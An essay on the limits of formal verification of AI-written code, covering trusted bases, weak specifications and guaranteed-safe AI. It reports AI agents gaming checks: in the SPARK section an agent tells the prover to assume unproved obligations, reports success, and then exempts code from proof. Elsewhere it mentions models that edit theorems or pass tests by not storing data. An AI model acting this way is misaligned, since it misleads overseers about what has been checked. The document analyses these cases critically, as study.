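People misread even short formulas, so it matters how much formal text a verified project leaves them to read. They can skip the proof, because a machine checks every step, but they must still read the trusted base, which is everything the proof relies on but does not check. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Their paper, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, lists three questions that a checked proof leaves to reviewers: whether the formal specification is right, whether the theorems cover the properties this code needs, and what the theorems assume.

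### What a checked proof takes for granted

The same paper includes a small theorem about `reduce`, a function that uses two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction to compute the remainder when a number *x* is divided by 3,329. People must read the theorem's precondition, that *x* is below 6,658, and its postcondition, that the result equals the remainder. Lean checks the two lines of proof commands that follow, so nobody has to read them.

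The function `reduce` needs a precondition because its shortcut fails for large numbers. It estimates how many times 3,329 goes into *x*. For *x* = 2,173,836 the estimate is 653, which is one too many, and the final subtraction goes below zero. The proof of any verified function that calls `reduce` has to show that *x* is below 6,658. Ho and colleagues therefore don't require people to trust or review the statements about internal functions. No later proof relies on the functions that outside programs call, so people have to read the preconditions and postconditions of those functions and trust the calling programs to respect the preconditions.

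Some assumptions are easy to miss because they take up a single symbol. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model had to formalise a deliberately wrong step in algebra: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion follows from that premise, and Lean will accept a proof of the wrong step. A reviewer who compared the two equations with the original but skipped the declaration of *x* would find nothing wrong.

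A proof also concerns a model of the program, which may differ from the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model from the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying algorithm. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

SymCrypt avoids this risk by using a fixed program, Aeneas, to translate the Rust code into Lean. People must then trust the translator and the Rust compiler. The trusted base depends on the route from proof to running code. For example, Lean (2026) describes verified code for adding random noise to data, which Amazon Web Services deploys through a custom extractor, so the trusted base includes the extractor but not Lean's own compiler.

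Proofs about compiled machine code remove the compiler from the trusted base, but they add models of the processor and of how the operating system runs a program. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that these models need checking too.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about an ordinary Linux program on an x86 processor. The proof assumes one particular processor, an operating system that never refuses the program memory, and no outside interference. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way, but it also allows a run to crash during start-up, before main begins. A program that always crashed during start-up would therefore satisfy the theorem, as long as it had written nothing forbidden first.

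Leip separates the review a team does once from the review it must repeat for every program. The checker and the machine model serve many programs, but each program has its own theorem to review. A machine model is also easier to test than a specification. Engineers can run the same instructions on the model and on a real chip and compare the results, but they have no device that outputs a user's intent for comparison with a specification.

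### Security properties for Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code to verify security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted text, which contain the specifications and a model of the AArch64 processor, so there is about one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the summary attached to DeepMind's announcement, gives a lower count of over three million lines of proof, which would still be more than 100 for each trusted line.

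*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that people had to review about 1% of the codebase. Experts decided what to prove, Signal's staff gave feedback on the method, and an agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, confirmed that it proved the approved specification.

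Reading 26,000 lines is feasible but not quick. At 100 lines an hour, one careful reading takes 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. The 6.5 million lines of proof would take more than 30 years at the same rate. Length also increases the chance that a mistake survives. If each line had a one-in-100,000 chance of containing a fault that reviewers miss, the chance of at least one such fault in the trusted text would be:

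1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 23%

The true rate is unknown. Part of the text describes the processor, and other projects can reuse and test that description. The rest includes some difficult ideas, such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. Cryptographers have studied both for years, so reviewers can compare the Lean versions with published definitions. They still have to judge whether the formal attacker can do everything a real one can, because a theorem about a weak attacker is easy to prove and gives little assurance.

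DeepMind also tested whether its specifications could expose real faults. According to Schock, the researchers put two old, long-fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. For each bug, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is a stronger result than the mutant check described earlier usually gives, because a proof of insecurity shows that the specification rejects the faulty code, while a failed proof could have meant only that the agents gave up. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

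Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a WIRED report that the project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover only a small program built around the library's one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels (leaks through effects such as timing) among the things left out. Omitting key generation is serious for users, because none of the proved guarantees would help someone whose keys an attacker could guess.

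### Proving that programs do not crash

Signal's specifications took expert judgement because someone has to define secrecy before anyone can prove it. Crashes rarely need a definition. Anthropic and the start-up Theorem used this in October 2026 to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries, starting from existing tests.

The tests were fuzz tests, short programs that each pass an arbitrary string of bytes to a library function. A tool called a fuzzer runs each test on millions of generated strings and reports any that cause a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, which cover every string up to 64 MB rather than only those the fuzzer tried. Claude then proved that no such input causes a failure, writing about 180 million lines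 for the proof checker Rocq.

The same sentence serves as the specification for both an image decoder and an XML parser. The user's intent also needs little investigation, since people who disagree about what else an image decoder should do will agree that it shouldn't crash or overwrite memory. The proofs also had practical value. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

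The fuzz test still contains some choices specific to each library. Its writer chose which functions to call and with what settings, and the theorem covers nothing else. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems apply to 239 such entry points and rule out failed assertions, which are checks that programmers write into their own code. Some of the theorems therefore prove more than the absence of crashes. If a fuzz test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original, then proving that the assertion never fails proves that decompression recovers the data. A decoder that ignored its input and exited would pass a test without assertions.

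The theorems also describe programs running on a modelled RISC-V processor under a modelled Linux. Leip quotes the project as acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library. The project used musl, a compact version, while most Linux systems use glibc. For the function that compares two strings, musl's version compiled for RISC-V has 14 instructions and four branches, while the glibc version Leip had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

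A proof about the RISC-V program therefore doesn't cover the program on someone's laptop, which depends on a different compiler, processor and C library. The proof still makes many faults less likely there, because a missing bounds check in the source code, for example, would usually cause trouble on both machines.

### Published standards

SymCrypt's theorems establish that each function computes what a cryptographic standard requires, as well as that it doesn't crash. Reviewers can therefore compare the specification with the text of the standard, which Ho and colleagues treat as the source of truth. The standard for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys meant to resist quantum computers, gives its algorithms in pseudocode, and the Lean version follows them line by line, with the same loops and nearly the same symbols. If a loop could be written more elegantly in Lean, the team keeps the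 standard's loop and proves separately that the elegant version is equivalent.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that this lets cryptographers and proof engineers review the two texts side by side. The standards body has already decided, after public review, what a key-agreement method should do, so a reviewer doesn't have to work out what everyone would want from one. Users who need their software to work with other people's have good reason to accept that decision. This is close to the case David Gries had in mind, in which the customer supplies the specification as a contract.

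Besides reading its specifications, the team runs them on official test vectors, which are inputs published with their correct outputs. The engineers also prove facts that should hold if the specification is right. For example, one part of ML-KEM, the number-theoretic transform, is supposed to turn a slow multiplication of polynomials into a fast one, and Ho and colleagues prove that the pseudocode computes a transform with this property. That proof checks the standard as well as the team's copy of it, since a misprint in the standard would make the theorem false. Another proof confirms the standard's claim that decryption almost never fails.

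The whole Lean development has 237,000 lines for 16,700 lines of Rust. Agents write most of the proofs and help draft the specifications. Verifying the transform took about six months. Adding a new algorithm now takes an agent about a week, followed by a few days of human review, so reading has become a substantial share of the work. Microsoft also generates web pages that list each function's preconditions, postconditions and remaining assumptions, so that a developer who doesn't know Lean can notice when a statement is too weak.

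A standard helps only if the theorem refers to it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the language Ada with a prover called GNATprove. The prover confirmed 49,280 proof obligations. Most of the software implements public standards, but for the newer encryption methods and all the network protocols, the obligations covered only run-time errors such as overflows and reads outside an array, not whether the code computed the right answer.

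Two defects passed every proof. The agent's code for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method, packed two bits of the message into each coefficient at every size, which is right only for the smallest. In the SSH protocol for remote login, both ends compute their keys by hashing a shared secret *K*, a value *H* that summarises the exchange so far, a letter *X* and a session identifier, in that order. The agent swapped *H* and *X*. The opening handshake doesn't use these keys, so it appeared to work.

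Automated tests caught both mistakes. The official vectors for the larger sizes exposed the FrodoKEM defect, although the vectors for the smallest size had passed. The SSH defect appeared when the program tried to exchange an encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have exchanged packets without error, because both would have swapped the fields in the same way. Philipp concludes that the main human duty is to check the specification against the standard. A more complete specification would also have helped. SymCrypt's theorems compare the code's results with the standard, so a FrodoKEM encoder that packed the wrong number of bits could not satisfy them.

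Philipp's reviewers had to watch for missing proofs as well as errors. While working on ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it inserted commands telling the prover to assume them and then reported success. After a person noticed and the instructions prohibited this, the agent began to mark pieces of code as exempt from proof. An automatic ban on exemptions would not work, because code that handles network connections legitimately needs them. Somebody therefore has to read the list of exemptions and judge each one, which adds to the text people must still read.

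### Theorems of one line

A theorem can be short enough for anyone to read and still leave most of the intent unstated. In de Moura (2026), in *Why Lean?*, Lean's chief architect presents lean-zip, for which a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved that decompression undoes compression. In slightly simplified form:

```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
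    (h : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

For any data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte) and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original. This statement relies on almost no trusted definitions. It doesn't describe the compressed format, because the decompressor only has to reverse what the compressor does.

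Now consider a pair of programs that never compress anything:

```
compress data level := data
decompress data     := .ok data
```

Replacing `compress data level` with `data` in the theorem gives `decompress data = .ok data`, which is true by definition for every input, even without the size limit. The theorem would also hold for a pair of programs that used a format no other software could read, just as two copies of Philipp's faulty SSH program could communicate with each other.

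The real lean-zip is much better than this, and de Moura reports that it also passed the test suite. Those tests are evidence about things the round-trip theorem doesn't cover. A proof that the code conforms to the published format would be stronger evidence of compatibility, and OpenNET reports that Anthropic completed such a proof for the zlib code in the Linux kernel. But the format allows a program to store data uncompressed, so conforming to it doesn't guarantee smaller files.

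The missing requirement is hard to add. Requiring every output to be shorter than its input would be too strict, because no program can do that and also meet the round-trip requirement. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so a program that shortened every *n*-bit string would give two of them the same output, and decompression could not recover both. People want their own files to become smaller, which is easier to test than to formalise. A specification could at least require that the output never be much longer than the input.

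Other short theorems depend heavily on definitions. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, concerns the points where a function called zeta equals zero. In ordinary notation, the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, is roughly:

```
for every complex number s with zeta(s) = 0,
  if s is not 1 and s is not -2, -4, -6, ...,
  then the real part of s is 1/2
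```

A machine-checked proof of this statement can be any length without adding to what people must read. But the three lines are meaningful only if `zeta` is the right function. If its definition contained a mistake, the theorem could be true and have nothing to do with prime numbers. Readers don't have to rely on the definition alone, because Mathlib also contains proofs that its zeta function has the properties mathematicians expect. For example, it equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum converges. A wrong definition would have made such theorems impossible to prove. The statement excludes *s* = 1 because the mathematical function has no value there, but a Lean function has to return something for every input.

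### Projects that need less reading

The projects differ far more in how much judgement their specifications require than in how well a machine can check their proofs.

| Project | Machine-checked proof | Source of the specification | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal's library | about 6.5 million lines | security properties formalised for the project | 26,000 lines, including a processor model |
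| 123 open-source libraries | about 180 million lines | existing fuzz tests | what the tests call, and the machine model |
| SymCrypt | 237,000 lines, specifications included | published standards | whether two texts match, and the stated assumptions |
| SPARK collection | 49,280 obligations | an agent's contracts | the contracts, their gaps and the exemptions |
| lean-zip | round-trip theorem | the round-trip property | what else a user needs |

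The successful cases each need only a short review, but for different reasons. Crash-freedom is a generic property, so nobody has to discover what a particular user wants. Many people have already examined and accepted the text of a standard. Every new theorem that uses a shared definition is another chance to find a mistake in it. A team that writes its own definition of "session" or "attacker" gets that benefit only if other people later use it.

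An older program can also serve as the specification, in place of a new one. SymCrypt's engineers ported some of its algorithms from C to Rust, and the AI behind lean-zip started from a C library. In such a project, someone could try to prove that the new program returns the same output as the old one on every input. The theorem would not mention compression or encryption, and a person could read it in moments. But it would also require the new program to reproduce every bug in the old one. If a team had ported a version of libsignal that contained the two old vulnerabilities, proving exact equivalence would have meant keeping them. This is a real drawback, since Claude found hundreds of bugs in libraries people had been using and fuzzing for years. The team can list deliberate exceptions, but then people have to read and judge the list.

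Most software that people ask models to write has no standard behind it, and often no predecessor. The rules for a shop's discounts or a company's user accounts exist only in the minds of the people who run them. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, is an attempt to organise review for this kind of software. It starts from the observation that an agent can produce tens of thousands of lines in one sitting, after which reviewers skim and approve. The kit asks them to spend their time on intent instead:

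1. An agent reads the existing code, asks questions and records the team's answers in a document written in plain language.
2. Two reviewers must approve this document before any implementation begins.
3. The system turns the parts that can be formalised into a Verus specification. Parts it can't prove, such as the behaviour of an outside cryptography library, become requirements to test.
4. An agent writes the code, Verus checks the proof, and a model looks for gaps.
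5. If the specification contradicts itself, the conflict returns to the team as a decision.

The finished change comes with a record of which claims rest on proofs and which on tests. The approval step is meant to prevent what GitHub Next calls "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification and proves something that rules out almost nothing. A GitHub Next diagram shows human review becoming shorter and happening earlier, but GitHub Next describes the proportions as illustrative and not measured, so the reduction in review is still a hypothesis.

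The kit's example of an intent is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is a digital pass that lets its holder act as an administrator. As a formula, this means that if an account receives an admin token, it is an admin account, so a program that never gives anyone an admin token satisfies it. Although the sentence is in plain English and needs no training to read, it has the same gap as GPT-4's postcondition for shared elements, which the empty list satisfied. To close the gap, the two reviewers would have to add that an admin account that logs in correctly gets an admin token.

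They also approve the English rather than the formula that Verus proves. PDD Kit is advertised as requiring no background in formal methods, so the reviewers may be unable to check the translation themselves. If the formula mistranslated an approved sentence, the team would have a valid proof of something neither reviewer had read.

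## Whether weak specifications undercut verification of AI-written code

A team with a valid proof of something nobody has read can still truthfully call its program formally verified. This is the starting point of an argument that weak specifications undercut the verification of AI-written code:

1. A proof gives us reason to trust a program only if its specification captures what we want.
2. Language models increasingly write the specifications.
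3. Weak specifications are easy to write and hard to notice.
4. The label "verified" is therefore little reason to trust AI-written code, and it may lead people to check the code less carefully than they otherwise would.

The argument matters most where nobody reads the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes StrongDM, a security software company whose AI team announced in February 2026 that its members neither write nor review code. Instead, they design specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores. If a specification is weak, the test scenarios are the only remaining protection.

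### How far the premises hold

A proof can be useful even if the specification captures only part of what we want. Proofs that image decoders don't crash don't show that the pictures come out right, but they are valuable to anyone who fears attacks through malformed files. However, a proof supports trust in a property only if the specification states that property correctly.

Models do write a growing share of specifications, though some projects still take theirs from published standards or existing tests.

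The premise about weak specifications has the most evidence. Tolmach and Klaus collect results from several research groups. When one agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean, 89.5% of its translations compiled but only 60.5% were faithful. In a study of specifications for Verus, model judges missed a quarter of the failures. Another study found that models trained to formalise mathematics silently corrected false statements. The models best at formalising true statements did this most, so a good score on true statements can hide the problem.

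Formal text can be written as carelessly as any other text. Suppose a team proves that a translator preserves the meaning of programs, but the theorem assumes that every program eventually stops. The proof then doesn't cover a web server, which should run until someone shuts it down. Or suppose a model can't verify a program because it is too complicated, so it writes a simpler one and proves that correct instead. Lean would accept this proof as well as the first, even though the bugs may well have been in the complicated parts of the original program.

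A model could also exploit a bug in the proof checker, but engineers have a good defence against that. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, explains in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that users can export a Lean proof and run it through several checkers, two of which are themselves verified. Extra checkers don't help with a weak specification, because they will all correctly accept the proof.

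Weak specifications are hard to notice mainly for people who only read them or look only at the verifier's verdict. They are easier to notice for teams that use a solver to search for unwanted outputs the specification allows.

### What people take "verified" to mean

When verification took years, a proof was some evidence that its specification was worth proving. Keles argues that people who heard CompCert or seL4 called "formally verified" assumed that researchers with their reputations at stake had not proved something trivial. Both projects still had bugs, even though they went through extensive peer review and other researchers built on them.

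If AI produced a proof in an afternoon with no human effort, the proof's existence is no sign that anyone thought hard about what to prove. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold.

Keles is optimistic about verification but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they proved and list what the proof trusts and leaves out. On this view, nobody has to review the proof itself, but people do have to review its definitions, its model of the program and the prover. A mistake in any of these can invalidate a claim about all inputs. A bug report is easier to trust because it claims only that one failure exists, which a person can check directly.

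The label "verified" could mislead even before models wrote many specifications. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from one company. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover, including a bug that caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs. One was a wrong constant in the specification and proof code for ML-KEM, and another was a wrong specification of multiplication for ML-DSA, a digital signature method. Both methods have published standards, so a specification can be wrong even when there is an authoritative text to copy.

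*On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, quotes claims by the company behind libcrux that the library "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". The post takes these claims to mean that the library is free of bugs, but proving particular properties cannot establish that.

A week later, Bhargavan (2026) gave the company's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan writes that the company always tells users and customers what it verifies, against which specifications and under what assumptions. But it had begun revising its documentation to make this clearer, and Bhargavan warns against oversimplifying to reach a larger audience. Both sides agree that claims should be precise, though they disagree about how precise the company's had been.

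Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found that it had the same types of failure, but that the projects differed greatly in how they documented their scope and whether they routinely reran their proofs. This supports Keles's proposal. Precise labels would have warned users about the nine vulnerabilities outside the proofs, but not about the wrong constant, because "decompression matches the standard" was a precise claim but a false one.

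A proof can also fail to apply to the code it is meant to verify. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies places where hax, a tool that translates Rust into a language for proofs, changes the meaning of the code. A user who sees only "verified" cannot know that the proof was about a translation.

### Moving trust to something smaller

The case for verification starts with the bugs people miss without it. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of users. Models now write code far faster than people can read it. With a proof, people have to trust a proof-checking kernel of a few thousand lines and a specification that defines correct behaviour independently of the code, but not the model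 that wrote the code.

De Moura expects specification to become the core work of engineering and suggests, as a shortcut, using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. To find the elements that two lists share, the slow program could search the whole second list for each number in the first. A model would then write a faster version and prove that the two always return the same output.

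Writing the specification as a program rules out the flaw in GPT-4's postcondition. A program returns one output for each input, so it can't allow both [4, 5] and the empty list for the same input. The specification can still be too strict about order, or wrong for a user who wanted repeats kept.

Livshits argues in *The Specification Spectrum* that writing a complete formal specification for a "chaotic, real-world application" is often much harder than writing the program, and that the result is longer. Demanding proof then only moves the need for precision from the code to the specification. Livshits adds that even a perfectly verified core has to work with unverified databases, caches and outside libraries.

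These views conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different kinds of program. A fast method of multiplying polynomials is much more complicated than the definition of multiplication, so the definition can serve as a short, useful specification. But a shop's discount program may already be little more than a list of the shop's rules. Its specification would then repeat the program, so proving that the two match would achieve nothing.

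The shop can still specify a few properties, such as that nobody pays twice for one order. Lahiri recommends starting with partial specifications at points of likely ambiguity, where different models would write programs that behave differently, and adding more as the need for reliability grows. On a collection of hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, postconditions written by models caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. That is a poor basis for calling the projects verified, but a good result for a check that takes little effort.

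De Moura also argues that trying to prove a program correct exposes wrong assumptions, because some step of the proof will fail. This is true of assumptions that make a specification too strict or contradictory, but an assumption that weakens the specification usually makes the proof easier, so no step fails. De Moura also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". This holds for a fixed theorem, but a model that can edit the theorem can game the process, as the experiments with reinforcement learning showed.

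### Tests and code review have the same gap

Tests and code review can also miss the intent, because someone has to decide what each test should expect and a reviewer compares the code with their own idea of what it should do. A possible mismatch between specification and intent is therefore no more reason to dismiss proofs than to dismiss tests. Proofs should be judged by what they add to tests and review when the team's understanding of the task is the same.

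Tests can miss what people want. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests. In *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, Eisele (2026) gives an example in which someone changed a period in the design of a shopping-cart policy from 30 to 90 days, and all the old tests still passed because nobody had updated them. A formal specification would have had the same problem if nobody had updated it.

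Livshits's article recommends property-based testing over tests of single cases, but its own example is unintentionally weak. Property-based testing checks a general rule on thousands of random inputs, and the article's rule for a sorting function is that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies this rule, just as it satisfies GPT-4's postcondition. The single-case test that the rule is meant to improve on expects [1, 2, 3] for [1, 3, 2], so it would reject that function.

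Once the expected behaviour is settled, a proof has an advantage over tests because it covers every input. If a fault appears on one input in a million, ten thousand random tests will miss it 99% of the time, but the faulty code can't be proved to meet a specification that forbids the fault. The advantage is even greater for faults that an attacker can look for. However, if the team has misunderstood the request, the tests and the specification will probably share the misunderstanding, and the proof has no advantage.

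An experiment on the compression library lean-zip shows both the advantage and its limits. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then asked it to look for faults. In more than 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the ZIP archive reader, for which nobody had proved any theorems. A 156-byte file with a declared size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory. Claude also found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on.

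Both faults lay outside what the proofs covered. But the lack of faults found in the verified code is only partly evidence for the value of proof. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems, and the theorem that decompression undoes compression is about a different kind of fault. The experiment also shows that tests can add to proofs because they run the real program, including the parts that a proof assumes are correct.

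A specification can also save work each time the program changes. Lorica describes how agents repeatedly optimised lean-zip and had to restore the proof whenever a change broke it, so nobody had to inspect every change to know that compression preserved the data. In one benchmark, the optimised version compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust library, though other libraries were faster still.

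Even with this arrangement, the team would still have to measure file sizes, because the round-trip theorem also holds for a program that compresses nothing. Otherwise, the team could repeat the mistake made with the database that became faster by not storing anything.

Verification can also be useful without a faithful specification. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents translate functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each translation against real Python, then proved theorems about it. Python has no precise written definition that CPython could be proved to meet, but the work still produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of them describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. A developer can confirm a crash by running the code, without trusting any of the 18,898 theorems and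 lemmas.

Tolmach and Klaus draw the same distinction about a smaller project, in which the head of Claude Code had Claude formalise part of Anthropic's software and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but say such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

### The cost of false confidence

A valid proof can do harm if people respond by dropping other checks, though it can't make the program itself worse. Suppose a program would have 1,000 faults without any checking, and reviewers catch 60% of the faults that reach them. The table shows how many faults remain if reviewers still catch 60%, catch only 30%, or stop reviewing.

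| | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 30% | Nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Weak specification, proof excludes 20% of faults | 320 | 560 | 800 |
| Strong specification, proof excludes 90% of faults | 40 | 70 | 100 |

Even the weak specification reduces faults in every column. But if the "verified" label makes reviewers half as effective, the number of faults rises from 400 to 560. The proof would have to exclude at least 43% of faults to make up for the weaker review, and 60% to replace review altogether. With the strong specification, the team is better off even if nobody reviews the code.

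The calculation assumes that reviewers catch the same share of faults with or without a proof. This may overestimate the share they catch after a proof, because the faults that remain tend to be misunderstandings and missing requirements, which people are poor at noticing.

How often the label makes people less careful is uncertain. The complaints about libcrux show that people can read too much into it, but they don't measure how anyone's behaviour changed. More checks can also make people more careful. In Maintainable Software Podcast's *Gabriela Moreira* (2026), the head of Quint, a company that works on executable specifications, describes a codebase whose test suite grew from about 200 tests to 800 with the help of AI. Moreira trusted the larger suite less and checked more of the software's behaviour by hand.

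The harm also depends on what people would have done without the proof. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that he always accepts a model's changes and no longer reads them. For someone who works that way, the figures to compare are both in the last column, where a weak specification reduces faults from 1,000 to 800. False confidence does the most harm to teams that gave up a careful review process.

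### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to prove much more than that a program returns the right output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

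They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems, because testers can miss dangerous behaviour and a system might behave well only when it detects a test. They draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

A parser's specification concerns only inputs and outputs, while a safety specification also concerns what happens afterwards. The world model therefore supplies the kind of assumptions about the environment that Jackson and Zave described. Their turnstile example needed only a few facts about a barrier, but the assumptions for a general-purpose AI system could include how people, markets and ecosystems respond to its actions.

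Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Suppose we want a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and their circumstances. We could instead forbid only advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A specification of harm can therefore fail because the world model is wrong, because the definition is wrong, or because no definition would satisfy everyone affected.

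They rank possible safety specifications from level 0, no specification at all, to level 7, a complete account of everything people might want in every context. Hand-written specifications of limited properties are at level 3, and engineers already use them routinely, for example to keep drones within a safe region. At level 4, the specification is written in logic but relies on neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define. If one of those concepts is harm, the network's classification is a proxy for what people mean by it. The network then becomes part of the trusted base, and nobody can review it line by line as they could a definition.

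The world model can be uncertain too, and the guarantee can take this into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system proved safe according to the model will meet its specification in reality with probability at least:

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If each step has a one in 1,000 chance of error, the guaranteed probability of meeting the specification over 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step, which someone has to justify. Even then, the 99% covers only meeting the specification, and a system can meet a weak specification and still cause harm.

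One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers informal assurances, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong or incomplete, as in Smith's example of the warning system and the rising moon.

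They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing. A guarantee has to cover every harmful result of everything the system might do. That could be much harder than predicting the results of one plan that works, which is all a dangerous system needs to do.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model need not predict what people will do. It can allow a range of behaviour, and the verifier can require safety in every case. But the range is hard to choose. If a self-driving car's model lets pedestrians do anything physically possible, the only car that provably never hits anyone may be one that stays parked. If the model excludes unusual behaviour, the guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs into the road. A parked car also satisfies "never hit anyone",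 so that specification is too weak to describe a useful car.

A capable AI system makes gaps in a specification more dangerous. A programmer who wants a working sorting function has no reason to look for useless programs that meet its specification. A system searching for the best way to achieve a goal may consider many plans, and it could choose a harmful one that the specification allows. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. This helps with goals for which more is always better, but a plan nobody would accept can still satisfy a specification completely.

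Mistakes are also harder to correct. If a parser's specification omits something, users can report the failure and developers can add the missing requirement. But the disasters that guaranteed-safe AI is supposed to prevent might leave no opportunity to revise the specification.

Later work has not removed these difficulties. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to use, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and updates. *Containment Verification* (2026) aims for a narrower guarantee about the actions an AI agent can take through a verified software boundary. That guarantee doesn't cover properties such as truthfulness and manipulation.

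Formal proof may still become more important as AI systems produce arguments that experts can't follow. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on overseeing advanced AI, argues that formalisation reduces the human task to checking that the formal statement is the one we meant. This removes much of the work in mathematics, where the statements are often short, but checking the statement may be most of the work when the goal is safety in the real world.

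### When verification keeps its value

Verification keeps most of its value when people know which property a proof establishes and have good reason to want that property. Both conditions usually hold for a parser that must not crash or a cipher with a published standard. In other cases, someone who knows what the program is for has to examine the specification and the outputs it allows. Whether a person or a model first drafted the specification matters little, as long as the model that writes the proof can't change it afterwards.

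The guarantee is also more useful when a program changes often, because the team can reuse a specification it has already reviewed. De Moura points out that a specification for a medical device or a voting system contains value judgements, so someone has to decide what "correct" means. Publishing a formal specification lets other people see that decision and object to it, though it doesn't settle what "correct" should mean.

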